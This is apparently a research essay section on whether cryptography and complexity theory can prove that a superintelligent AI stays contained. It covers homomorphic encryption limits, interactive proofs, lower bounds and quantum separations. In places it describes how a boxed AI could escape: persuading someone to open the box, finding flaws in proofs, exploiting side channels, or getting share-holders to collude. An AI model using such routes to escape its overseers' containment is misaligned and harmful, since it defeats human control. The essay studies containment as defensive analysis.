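Perfectly secret homomorphic encryption was already known to be impossible on ordinary computers when *Limitations on information theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* (Yu, Pérez-Delgado and Fitzsimons, 2014) proved that quantum states do not make it practical. If the ciphertext reveals nothing about the data, all the information about the data stays with the keyholder. The machine can then only send back something that makes the keyholder's decryption step carry out the program. Its reply must therefore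 be long enough to identify the program, which takes at least log2 |S| qubits, where S is the set of programs the scheme can run. There are (2^n)! reversible operations on n bits, so a scheme that can run all of them needs a reply of about 8,800 qubits for 10 bits of data and more than 10^21 qubits for 64 bits.

Newman and Shi (2017), in *Limitations on Transversal Computation through Quantum Homomorphic Encryption*, found that allowing a small leak hardly helps. Newman (2018), in *Further Limitations on Information-Theoretically Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption*, gives a lower bound of 2^n(1 − H(ε)) qubits of communication. Here ε measures how well an observer can tell two ciphertexts apart, and H(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With ε = 0.01, the bound is still 92% of 2^n.

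These theorems do not rule out every perfectly secret box. They apply when one machine runs the program without help, so they do not conflict with the 1988 result on shared computation. Newman also stresses that they leave open schemes for programs of limited size. There are far fewer such programs, so the reply need not be so long. An AI that runs for a fixed number of steps is one such program. Newman cites evidence, but no proof, against perfect secrecy even here for one natural type of scheme.

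Liang's later schemes keep the key away from the machine by giving the keyholder more work. Most of that work comes from one kind of gate, now usually called the T gate, which leaves an error that depends on the key.

- In Liang (2014), in *Quantum fully homomorphic encryption scheme based on universal quantum circuit*, the machine sends a qubit to the keyholder after every T gate, and the keyholder corrects it and sends it back.
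- In Liang (2018), in *Teleportation-based quantum homomorphic encryption scheme with quasi-compactness and perfect security*, the keyholder can wait until the end, but the work of decryption grows in proportion to the number of T gates. Liang proves that no perfectly secret scheme without interaction can do better if it has to handle every program.

A language model with eight billion parameters does at least eight billion multiplications for each token it produces, and each multiplication takes hundreds of T gates. The keyholder would therefore have to make more than a trillion quantum corrections for each token.

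Even if the box existed, had a proof of perfect secrecy and had convinced thousands of cryptographers, Terrisse would give a superintelligence about a 95% chance of finding a flaw in it. Terrisse also worries that people might trust boxed AIs too much, and that a malicious owner could use a box to hurt a conscious AI.

One commenter asked what use a box would be if nothing came out of it, and doubted that a formal proof was worth pursuing for its own sake. Terrisse answered that running a superintelligence is never useful, and that the box is for when somebody runs one anyway. Terrisse would not let out even 256 bits, and thought a superintelligence could easily persuade somebody to open the box with 2^16 bits, enough for 8,192 characters of text. Christiano's box was meant to deliver an answer, so Terrisse's plan gives up most of the original purpose.

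### Interactive proofs

If an AI gives answers, people need a way to tell whether they are true. An interactive proof lets a weak computer, called the verifier, check claims made by a prover that may have unlimited computing power. The verifier runs in polynomial time and can use random bits. Under the definition in MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026), an honest prover can get a true claim accepted with a probability of at least 2/3, and no prover can get a false claim accepted with a probability above 1/3. Repeating the exchange enough times makes the chance of error as small as needed.

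The main example is the sum-check protocol, in which a prover claims that H is the sum of a polynomial f over all 2^n ways of setting its n variables to 0 or 1. No variable in f is raised to a power above d. With 50 variables, the sum has about 10^15 terms, too many for the verifier to add up. All arithmetic takes place in a finite field F, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime, and |F| is the number of elements in F.

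1. The prover sends a polynomial g1(x). If the prover is honest, this is the sum of f with the first variable left as x and the others set to 0 or 1 in every possible way.
2. The verifier checks that g1 has degree at most d and that g1(0) + g1(1) = H.
3. The verifier picks a random element r1 of the field and sends it to the prover. The prover must now show that the remaining sum, with the first variable fixed at r1, equals g1(r1).
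4. They repeat this for each of the other variables.
5. At the end every variable has a random value. The verifier calculates f once, at those values, and compares the result with the prover's last polynomial.

For example, let f(x, y) = xy + 2x + y, modulo 11. Its four values at inputs of 0 and 1 are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the true sum is 7. Suppose the prover claims that it is 9. The correct polynomial, 5x + 1, would fail the verifier's check because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 + 6 = 7. The prover sends 7x + 1 instead, which passes because 1 + 8 = 9. The verifier then picks r1 = 3. Since 7 × 3 + 1 = 22, which is 0 modulo 11, the prover must now show that f(3, 0) + f(3, 1) = 0, but the true sum is 5.

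To pass the next check, the prover sends 9y + 1 instead of the correct polynomial, 4y + 6. The verifier picks r2 = 8. The prover's polynomial gives 73, which is 7 modulo 11, but f(3, 8) = 38, which is 5 modulo 11. The verifier rejects the claim because the two values differ.

The false and honest polynomials agree only at x = 0 in the first round and only at y = 1 in the second. The prover could escape detection only if the verifier picked one of those values, which had a chance of about 17%. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. A lying prover therefore has a chance of at most d/|F| of escaping detection in each round, and at most nd/|F| over all n rounds. With 50 variables, degree 3 and a field of about 2^61 elements, the overall bound is 150/2^61, or about 6.5 × 10^-17.

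This bound does not depend on the prover's computing power. A superintelligence could work out every possible polynomial in advance, but it must send one before it learns the random number used to test it.

Shamir used sum-check in 1990 to prove that IP (the class of problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs) equals PSPACE (the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory). For example, a superintelligence could prove to a user with a laptop that White can force a win within a set number of moves on an enormous chessboard, even though the full strategy would be too long to write down. Without random numbers, interactive proofs would cover only NP.

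Producing such a proof can take a great deal of computation, even for an honest prover. In Shamir's protocol, as MIT explains, proving the result of a computation that uses S units of memory takes at least 2^(S log S) steps. A later protocol, GKR, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum, keeps the prover's work polynomial in the size of the computation. The verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input and on how many steps must run in sequence. Neural networks suit GKR in this respect because they do most of their arithmetic in parallel.

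But neural networks also round their numbers, and graphics processors may add them in a different order each time, so two runs of the same program can give slightly different results. Sum-check needs exact equality. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues note that existing systems convert the calculation to exact arithmetic, which adds substantial overhead, and propose a version that accepts small errors. With real numbers, the error a prover might hide can grow exponentially with the product of the number of variables and the polynomial's degree, so a large sum would need very precise arithmetic.

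### Proofs and arguments

Most systems in practical use rely instead on succinct arguments, which are short and quick to check. An argument works like a proof but is sound only against a prover with limited computing power. The compact zero-knowledge proofs in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan are succinct arguments.

Many succinct arguments start from an interactive proof and remove the conversation with the Fiat–Shamir transform. The prover calculates the verifier's "random" numbers with a hash function, a fixed procedure that scrambles data unpredictably. This produces a single document that anyone can check later, but it also lets the prover make unlimited attempts in private. With the sum-check figures above, a false claim would pass after roughly 2^60 attempts. Designers use larger fields to make such a search impractical, but no field is large enough to stop a prover with unlimited computing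 power.

The hash function may also have a weakness that makes a false claim much easier to prove. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that the Fiat-Shamir transform can fail for a succinct argument based on GKR, a standard protocol. Earlier examples used protocols that researchers had designed to fail. According to Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the result is exciting in theory but still needs highly contrived conditions and is unlikely to lead to practical attacks. The interactive version of GKR remains sound against any prover because a real verifier picks the random numbers.

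### What these guarantees assume instead

All of these methods depend on randomness that the attacker cannot predict. If a computer stretches a 128-bit seed into a long one-time pad, there are only 2^128 possible pads. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try them all, and for a long message probably only one would give readable text. The pad's security would then depend on a hardness assumption. In an interactive proof, a prover that could predict the verifier's choices could convince the verifier of any claim, even a false one.

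Keys have to stay secret as well, and a proof about ciphertexts does not cover the machine that makes them. Terrisse's example is the 131-B2, a machine the US Army and Navy used for one-time pads in the Second World War. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an oscilloscope across the room jumped whenever the machine combined a message with its key. The jumps revealed the message without any codebreaking.

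Secret sharing is secure only if the people or machines holding the shares stay separate. In the example above, an AI that persuaded two of the three people to cooperate would learn the secret.

An interactive proof also needs a claim with an exact mathematical meaning. GKR can show that a given program produced a given output from a given input, but showing that the output is harmless would need a formal definition of harm, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan.

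## What has been proved about hard computations?

Lower bounds offer a weaker guarantee than perfect secrecy. A lower bound is a proof that a task needs at least a certain amount of time or memory, so the guarantee holds only if the AI has less than that. Mathematicians have proved many such bounds. But a containment scheme needs a task that is easy for the defender and hard for the AI, and most proved bounds apply equally to both.

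### The time hierarchy theorem

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For example, some problem takes a computer slightly more than n^3 steps, and no program can solve it in n^2. The proof constructs such a problem:

*Given the text of a program, n symbols long, does that program answer "no" within n^3 steps when it runs on its own text?*

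To find out whether a program answers "no" within n^3 steps when given its own text, of length n, a computer can run the program for that many steps, with some extra work to keep count. Suppose that a program Q could always give the right answer in n^2 steps, and give Q its own text. If Q answers "no", it has done so within the time limit, so the right answer was "yes". If Q answers "yes", the right answer was "no". Q is wrong either way, so no such program exists. This method of proof, called diagonalisation, constructs a problem that every fast program fails to answer correctly on at least one input.

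The same argument shows that some problems need exponential time. No assumption is involved, and the theorem covers any program a superintelligence could write.

The hierarchy theorem still offers no protection, because it gives the defender no advantage over the AI. If a lock opened for anyone who answered the question above about a program of a million symbols, the defender would need about 10^18 steps to learn the answer, while the theorem guarantees only that the AI would need more than 10^12 steps on some inputs. The answer is also a single bit, so the AI could guess it correctly half the time. A useful lock needs a secret that makes the problem easy for whoever holds it, and the theorem does not supply one.

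### Restricted machines

Theorists have proved much larger bounds for weaker machines. A circuit is a network of gates, each computing a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The parity problem asks whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd.

A circuit can compute the parity of n bits, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd, with one layer of AND gates feeding a single OR gate, where the AND gates can also take negated inputs. Each AND gate must depend on all n bits, because otherwise flipping a bit it doesn't depend on would change the parity without changing the gate's output. Each AND gate therefore outputs 1 for exactly one input, and 2^(n−1) inputs have odd parity, so the circuit needs 2^(n−1) AND gates, or about 6 × 10^29 for 100 bits. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that with more layers, at any fixed depth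 d, the number of gates needed still grows roughly as 2^(n^(1/(d−1))), up to a constant in the exponent.

A laptop computes the parity of 100 bits instantly by reading them one at a time and keeping a running answer. Even a shallow circuit can do it with different gates. Let T_k be a gate that outputs 1 when at least k of the inputs are 1, which a unit in a neural network can easily do. Then

T_1 − T_2 + T_3 − T_4 + …

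equals 1 when the number of 1s is odd and 0 when it is even. Two layers are enough, so Håstad's theorem places no such limit on a neural network.

For circuits of any depth, the bounds proved for specific functions are tiny. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost every function of n bits needs about 2^n/n gates, but a defender could not compute such a function either, and needs a specific one with a short description. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved that one such function needs about 3.1n two-input gates, which was then a record. With a million input bits, that is about 3.1 million gates, a trivial amount of work.

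AI has recently proved bounds in another restricted setting, where a method may use only arithmetic operations. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two n × n matrices therefore takes about n^2.25 operations, and no arithmetic method has a smaller exponent. Checking whether AB = C takes fewer operations. A verifier picks a random list of numbers x and compares A(Bx) with Cx, which takes about 3n^2 multiplications. For n = 1,000,000, checking the answer takes 3 × 10^12 operations and finding it takes about 3 × 10^13, ignoring the unknown constant in the second figure. This gap between a defender's work and an AI's is proved, but a tenfold gap would hardly delay a capable system.

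### Merkle's puzzles

Ralph Merkle, then a student, found a larger gap in 1974. His method lets two people agree on a secret over a line that anyone can listen to. The idealised version uses a random function f, which assigns a fixed random value to each input. The only way to learn about f is to submit inputs and see what it returns. Suppose that f accepts N^2 different inputs.

1. Alice submits N random inputs and publishes the N values she gets back.
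2. Bob submits random inputs until he gets a value on Alice's list. About one input in N is Alice's, so this takes him about N tries.
3. Bob announces the value. Alice looks up the input that produced it, and that input is their shared secret.

An eavesdropper hears the value but does not know the input. Because f is random, the eavesdropper can only try inputs one after another, which takes about N^2/2 tries on average. With N = 1,000, Alice and Bob each make about 1,000 tries and the eavesdropper makes about 500,000.

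This has the right form for containment, since the defenders do less work than the attacker and the proof needs no hardness assumption. But the gap is only quadratic. If Alice and Bob each make a billion tries a second for about a second, so that N = 2^30, the attacker from the earlier examples, who makes 10^18 tries a second, needs about 0.6 seconds. For roughly 128 bits of security, they would need N = 2^64. At that speed, each would work for nearly 600 years, and Alice's list, at 32 bytes a value, would take up 590 exabytes.

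Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved in 2009 that if two parties agree on a secret key using only a random function, and evaluate it N times, an eavesdropper can find the key with at most about N² evaluations. Against Merkle's puzzles, a scheme of this kind, a quantum eavesdropper would need only about N evaluations, which removes the gap.

The sealed box is also an idealisation. In practice Alice and Bob would use a hash function, whose code is public, and an AI could study the code for a shortcut. The proof does not rule out such a shortcut, so the scheme would depend on a hardness assumption. A trusted server could hold a table of truly random values instead, but its operators could protect the secret more simply by refusing to answer the AI.

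### Limits on memory

In 2016, Ran Raz proved a bound for an attacker with limited memory but unlimited computing time. The secret key x consists of n random bits. The attacker sees a stream of samples, each containing a random n-bit string a and the parity of the bits of x in the positions where a has a 1.

With the key 101, the sample string 110 selects the first two bits, 1 and 0, and gives 1. The string 011 selects 0 and 1 and also gives 1. The string 111 selects all three and gives 0. Anyone who writes down these three samples can recover the key. The first and third samples together show that the last bit is 1, the second sample then shows that the middle bit is 0, and the first sample then shows that the first bit is 1.

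About n samples are generally enough, but storing them takes about n^2 bits. Raz proved that an attacker with less than n^2/25 bits of memory needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with n, however it compresses them.

The theorem gives an encryption scheme. To send a bit m, the sender picks a random a, computes the parity of the key bits that a selects, adds m to it (with 1 + 1 = 0), and sends the result together with a. The receiver knows the key x and can subtract the parity. The sender can reuse the key, which would be insecure with a one-time pad.

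For n = 1,000,000, the bound n^2/25 is only 4 × 10^10 bits, or 5 gigabytes, which is less than many phones have.

| Key length n (bits) | Size of key | Memory the attacker must have less than | Memory enough to store n samples | Data sent for a 1-kilobyte message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 125 kilobytes | 5 gigabytes | 125 gigabytes | 1 gigabyte |
| 10^8 | 12.5 megabytes | 50 terabytes | 1.25 petabytes | 100 gigabytes |
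| 10^10 | 1.25 gigabytes | 500 petabytes | 12.5 exabytes | 10 terabytes |

Llama-3-8B, a small language model by current standards, has 16 gigabytes of parameters, more than three times the limit in the first row. The limit in the last row would exclude nearly any attacker. However, a one-time pad of the same size could hide 1.25 gigabytes of messages without making them longer, and it would need no limit on memory.

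Of the bounds in this section, Raz's comes closest to a containment guarantee. It is proved for every possible method of attack, the defender's task is easy, and operators can count a computer's memory chips more reliably than they can judge an AI's skill at mathematics. They would also have to keep the AI from outside storage and old ciphertexts, because the theorem assumes that the attacker sees each sample only once. An AI that could reread old ciphertexts would not need to remember them.

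### Why stronger bounds are difficult to prove

Cryptography needs exponential bounds against general-purpose computers. Theorists have identified three barriers, each showing that a family of arguments cannot prove even P ≠ NP.

**Relativisation.** The proof of the hierarchy theorem runs Q and reverses its answer without examining how Q works. Such an argument stays valid if every program can also consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in one step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. The first solves any problem in PSPACE, which lets programs efficiently find any solution they can efficiently check. The second hides passwords that a program can check with one question but can find only by trying an exponential number of strings. Any argument that settled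 whether P equals NP and worked with every oracle would be wrong for one of these two, so a proof of P ≠ NP has to use some fact about how real computations work.

**Algebrisation.** The sum-check protocol does use such a fact, because it turns the steps of a computation into polynomials. Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE, a result that fails with some oracles. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a recent example in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Every problem in BQP has an interactive proof, but Adam Bouland and colleagues constructed an oracle with which some do not. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the barrier to such algebraic arguments. They let programs consult a polynomial version of the oracle and again found that P = NP with some oracles and P ≠ NP with others.

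**Natural proofs.** Many circuit bounds, including the one for parity, rely on a property that separates complicated functions from simple ones. Typically, most random functions have the property, no function with a small circuit has it, and a computer can test for it quickly from a full table of the function's values. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich pointed out in 1994 that such a test would break ciphers. Cryptographers build pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits but look random to anyone without the key, and the test would distinguish them from truly random ones. If sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, no proof of this kind can show that NP problems need large circuits. A containment scheme relies on such one-way functions existing, but if they do, the most familiar method of proof can't establish that they do.

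### Conjectured bounds

Because proofs were so scarce, theorists often worked from conjectured lower bounds instead. Several of these failed in October 2026.

The best-known conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, was that any method for 3SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI refuted it with a method that takes about 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))) steps. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. The method gives nothing new for problems such as finding the shortest round trip, because translating them into 3SAT adds too many variables.

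The refutation has no direct practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that its best algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to save any work. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems.

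Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes how Anthropic narrowly disproved two smaller conjectures. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero. Theorists thought this required essentially n^2 steps, but Anthropic found a method that takes n^1.9992. For a billion numbers, that saves about 1.6% of the work, ignoring constants. Anthropic also reduced the time for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from n^3 to n^2.9995.

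Gasarch had written two years earlier that the evidence for these conjectures was weaker than the evidence for P ≠ NP. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would solve every problem in NP quickly, which is a reason to doubt that one exists. A faster method for 3SUM would speed up only the 15 to 20 problems known to be equivalent to it. The failures of these conjectures therefore give more reason to doubt exact conjectured running times than to doubt P ≠ NP, but they show that AI can find algorithms that specialists had believed impossible.

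### The permanent and VP ≠ VNP

The VP ≠ VNP proofs of November 2026 concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square matrix, or table of numbers. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger matrices, each term is still a product of entries, one from each row and column. The permanent adds all the terms, while the determinant subtracts half of them. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) calculates both for the 3×3 matrix containing 1 to 9 in order, whose determinant is 0 and whose permanent is 450.

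The determinant and the permanent of an n × n matrix each have n! terms, far too many to add up when n is large. The determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts that compute it in polynomial time. Nobody has found similar shortcuts for the permanent, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exist for methods that use only addition and multiplication. VP is roughly the class of polynomials that such methods can compute with polynomially many operations. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of polynomials in VP. The permanent is among the hardest polynomials in VNP, and proving that it lies outside VP would prove VP ≠ VNP.

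According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c > 0. OpenAI's proof, released a few hours later, gives a similar bound with 5/4 instead of 4/3. Aaronson notes that the best known method takes about 2^n operations. Both proofs end with a form of diagonalisation, which Aaronson thinks is how they avoid the natural proofs barrier.

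Anthropic's bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it grows slowly. With c set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, it equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). For a matrix with a million rows and columns, that is about n^2.7 steps, compared with the n^2 steps needed to read the matrix. The exponent reaches 10 only when n = 2^1000.

The theorem does not imply P ≠ NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply: they can also examine individual bits and use them to determine the next step. Fortnow gives an example of how much weaker arithmetic may be. Deciding whether a simple logical formula can ever be true is NP-complete, but deciding whether an arithmetic circuit can ever give a nonzero result is easy, because if it can, random inputs almost always produce one. The theorem does not even imply the nearest equivalent of VP ≠ VNP for ordinary circuits, which is a claim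 about counting solutions.

Computing a permanent exactly is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, and nobody knows whether a fast way of finding one solution would give a fast way of counting them all. Gil therefore overstates the case in suggesting that P = NP would now require some trick for computing permanents with logical operations on bits.

Peter Bürgisser proved in 2000, assuming a form of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, that if VP equalled VNP then every problem in NP would have circuits of polynomial size. Under that assumption, a strong form of P ≠ NP therefore implies VP ≠ VNP, but the converse is not known. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the new proofs.

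The theorem also does not provide a one-way function, because such a function must be easy to compute and the permanent is hard. Cryptographers want problems whose typical cases are about as hard as the worst ones, and the permanent does have this property. Richard Lipton showed in 1991 that a method that computes the permanent modulo a large prime for nearly all matrices can be turned into one that works for every matrix. But a defender who used a random permanent as a lock would have to compute it too, and no shortcut is known.

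### How near is a proof of P ≠ NP?

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on the two proofs. Fortnow and Aaronson both believe P ≠ NP but disagree about how soon anyone will prove it.

Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every setting of a neural network's weights, and researchers do not even understand why neural networks work as well as they do. Fortnow compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon. In October he noted that OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts had brought a solution no closer, and that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

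On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he felt "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof was not far off. The run of new lower bounds had changed his mind, especially the one for matrix multiplication, which he had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

The new bounds support Aaronson on the speed of progress, since AI has proved in a few weeks several results that theorists had failed to prove for decades. Fortnow admits that in 2022 he did not imagine that AI would find proofs within five years. A reader of his blog argued that if AI can soon do centuries of mathematical research in months, betting against it is like betting that people would still be stuck after centuries. But the bounds for the permanent and for matrix multiplication both concern arithmetic operations, so they do not answer Fortnow's objection that nobody has a technique for general programs. Effort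 alone has not produced one so far. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project that had 117 AI agents working on the problem. After about twenty hours, the project had checked 457 minor results, with no sign that an answer was closer.

### Why P ≠ NP would not secure a cipher

The date of a proof that P ≠ NP matters less for containment than it might seem, because the statement concerns worst cases and what happens as inputs grow without limit.

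Suppose there were a method for solving 3SAT in n^(log log log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2. The exponent grows without limit, so the method is not polynomial and P ≠ NP could still be true. But the exponent is only about 2.1 for an input of a million symbols, and it reaches 3 at 2^256 symbols, far more than any computer could store. An AI with this method could solve every NP problem of practical size, including recovering the key to any ordinary cipher, even if P ≠ NP.

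P ≠ NP is also only a statement about worst cases. A lock needs randomly chosen instances that are hard to solve but whose solutions the defender knows, and P ≠ NP does not guarantee that such instances exist. Fortnow likewise points out that even if P ≠ NP, programs could work well on the problems people care about.

To prove a real cipher secure, a theorem would have to cover a fixed key length and typical keys. It might state that no circuit with fewer than 2^100 gates can recover more than one in a billion of the cipher's 256-bit keys. A proof of P ≠ NP need not give any such figure, and the record lower bound from 2022, 3.1 gates per input bit, would guarantee a minimum of fewer than a thousand gates for a 256-bit input.

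## Is there proof that quantum computers outperform classical ones?

If quantum computers can efficiently solve problems that classical (ordinary) computers cannot, people with a quantum computer would have an advantage over an AI that runs only on classical hardware. Such a gap between two kinds of computer is called a computational separation. Mathematicians have proved such separations only where the classical computer is severely restricted. Every claim that quantum computers outperform unrestricted classical ones depends on an unproved assumption.

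### Why there is no general proof

Nobody has proved in general that BQP (what a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time) is larger than BPP (what a classical computer with random bits can solve in polynomial time). BQP contains BPP, because a quantum computer can run any classical program, and PSPACE contains BQP. If BQP were larger than BPP, some problem in PSPACE would lie outside BPP and therefore outside P. A proof that BPP ≠ BQP would therefore also prove P ≠ PSPACE, which is still an open problem.

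The reason that PSPACE contains BQP also shows where quantum speedups come from. A quantum computer assigns each possible outcome a number called an amplitude, which can be negative, and the chance of seeing an outcome is the square of its amplitude. (In general amplitudes are complex numbers.) One common operation, the Hadamard gate, takes a qubit from 0 to either value with amplitude 1/√2. From 1, it goes to 0 with amplitude 1/√2 and to 1 with amplitude −1/√2. Applying the gate twice to a qubit that starts at 0 gives four paths, and the amplitude of each path is the product of its steps:

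| Path | Amplitude |
|---|---|
| 0 → 0 → 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 → 1 → 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 → 0 → 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 → 1 → 1 | −1/2 |

The two paths that end at 1 cancel, so the qubit always ends at 0. With coin flips instead of gates, it would end at 1 half the time. Designers of quantum algorithms arrange the paths so that those leading to wrong answers cancel. They must do this without knowing the right answer, and Aaronson (2022) explains in *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?* that only rather specialised problems seem to allow it.

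A classical computer can find any amplitude by adding up the contributions of the paths one at a time. This takes little memory, but a circuit with 100 Hadamard gates can have 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. To prove BPP ≠ BQP, someone would have to show that classical computers have no shortcut for simulating some quantum circuits.

### Separations relative to an oracle

Theorists can prove large quantum speedups for problems that involve an oracle, whose workings are hidden, by counting queries to the oracle instead of computational steps. In Simon's problem, the oracle computes a function f on n-bit strings that depends on a secret n-bit string s. Two different inputs give the same output if and only if they differ in exactly the bits where s has a 1. For example, if n = 3 and s = 110, flipping the first two bits of any input leaves the output unchanged, so f(000) = f(110) and f(001) = f(111).

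A classical program learns little until two of its inputs happen to give the same output, which takes about 2^(n/2) questions. A quantum computer can put all the inputs to the oracle at once and then make most of the results cancel. Each run leaves a random string that shares an even number of 1s with s. If two runs give 001 and 110, for example, the first means that the last bit of s is 0, and the second means that the first two bits are equal. Since s is not 000, it must be 110. About n runs are enough, so for n = 100 the quantum computer needs roughly a hundred questions and a classical one about 10^15.

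The proof applies only if the oracle's workings stay hidden. An AI that could read the code for f might find s without querying the oracle. In 2022 Aaronson wrote that nobody knew of a concrete function for which Simon's problem stays hard when a classical computer has the code.

In 2018 Ran Raz and Avishay Tal proved a stronger oracle separation, which concerns the polynomial hierarchy. A problem in NP is to decide whether some string passes a given quick check. The polynomial hierarchy also includes questions that alternate "for every" and "there is" a fixed number of times. One such question is whether a circuit is the smallest that computes its function, which means that for every smaller circuit there is an input on which the two disagree. If P = NP, the entire hierarchy equals P.

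Raz and Tal studied Forrelation, the problem of deciding whether one function resembles the Fourier transform of another. A quantum computer needs one query to solve it, while a classical computer needs about 2^(n/2). They proved that, with a suitable oracle, a variant of this problem is in BQP but outside the polynomial hierarchy. This suggests that quantum computers might keep an advantage even if P = NP. But the proof does not separate the classes without an oracle, which Raz told Communications of the ACM theorists almost never manage to do.

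*The Acrobatics of BQP* (2021) builds on Raz and Tal's result to describe an oracle that lets quantum computers count the solutions to any NP problem, while the polynomial hierarchy still has infinitely many distinct levels. Beliefs about what is hard for classical computers may therefore be a poor guide to what a quantum AI could do.

An oracle separation can also suggest a conclusion that is false without the oracle. Every problem in BQP has an interactive proof, but *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Bouland, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Forrelation to build an oracle for which this no longer holds. *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (2026) extends the result to quantum algorithms that never make mistakes and query the oracle at most three times.

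Bouland and colleagues' result also matters for overseers who want to check a quantum AI's answers with a classical computer. The known proof that BQP is inside IP gives a way to check such answers, but it needs a prover far more powerful than a quantum computer. Bouland and colleagues show that establishing a protocol with a realistic prover would need a method of proof that fails with some oracles. In 2018 Urmila Mahadev found a protocol that a quantum computer could run, but it assumes that lattice-based encryption is secure against quantum attack.

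Exponential speedups also seem to need structure, such as the hidden pattern in Simon's problem. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that AI had proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, the startup produced the proof with an internal Claude model. The conjecture implies that for nearly all oracles whose answers are random bits, a quantum computer has at most a polynomial advantage on yes-or-no questions about those answers.

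The argument turns a quantum algorithm that makes T queries to an oracle into a classical one. The probability that the quantum algorithm outputs "yes" is a polynomial in the oracle's bits, of degree at most 2T. The new theorem shows that such a polynomial either is nearly constant or has one bit with a substantial influence on its value. The classical algorithm reads that bit, finds the next influential one, and continues until the remaining bits have little effect on the value.

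The theorem does not cover search problems. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry described a search problem, based on a random function, that a quantum computer can solve exponentially faster than a classical one. A classical computer can easily check the answer, so a containment scheme could use a puzzle like this to tell quantum machines from classical ones. But a practical version would replace the random function with a short program, and would again depend on an unproven assumption that the problem is hard for classical computers. Solving the puzzle would also require a quantum computer with full error correction.

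### Shallow circuits

Bravyi, Gosset and König (2017), in *Quantum advantage with shallow circuits*, proved a separation between quantum and classical circuits without using an oracle or an unproven assumption. Their problem is to find a pattern of bits hidden in a quadratic formula. A quantum circuit can always solve it in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. If each gate in a classical circuit takes at most a fixed number of inputs, the circuit can succeed more than 7/8 of the time only if its number of layers grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length.

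In a classical circuit with D layers of two-input gates, each output bit depends on at most 2^D input bits, so the outputs of distant parts of a shallow circuit cannot be coordinated. Entangled qubits can still give coordinated results. The simplest example is a game for three players who cannot communicate. A referee picks 000, 011, 101 or 110 and sends each player one of the three bits. Each player answers with one bit, and the answers must add up to an even number if the referee picked 000 and to an odd number otherwise.

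Write a0 for the first player's planned answer to question 0, a1 for the answer to question 1, and so on. A plan that always won would have to satisfy four equations, with 1 + 1 = 0:

- a0 + b0 + c0 = 0
- a0 + b1 + c1 = 1
- a1 + b0 + c1 = 1
- a1 + b1 + c0 = 1

Each letter appears twice, so the left sides add up to 0, but the right sides add up to 1. No plan can satisfy all four equations, so classical players win at most three-quarters of the time. Players who share three entangled qubits can win every time.

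*Experimentally Testable Quantum Advantage in Shallow Circuits* (Bharti and Cabello, 2026) proposes running this game on a single 99-qubit processor. The classical competitor has unlimited time to prepare, but it must answer through a shallow circuit after receiving the questions. It can win at most 83.8% of the time with one layer of two-input gates, and at most 92.6% with two layers. The proof sets no limit for three layers.

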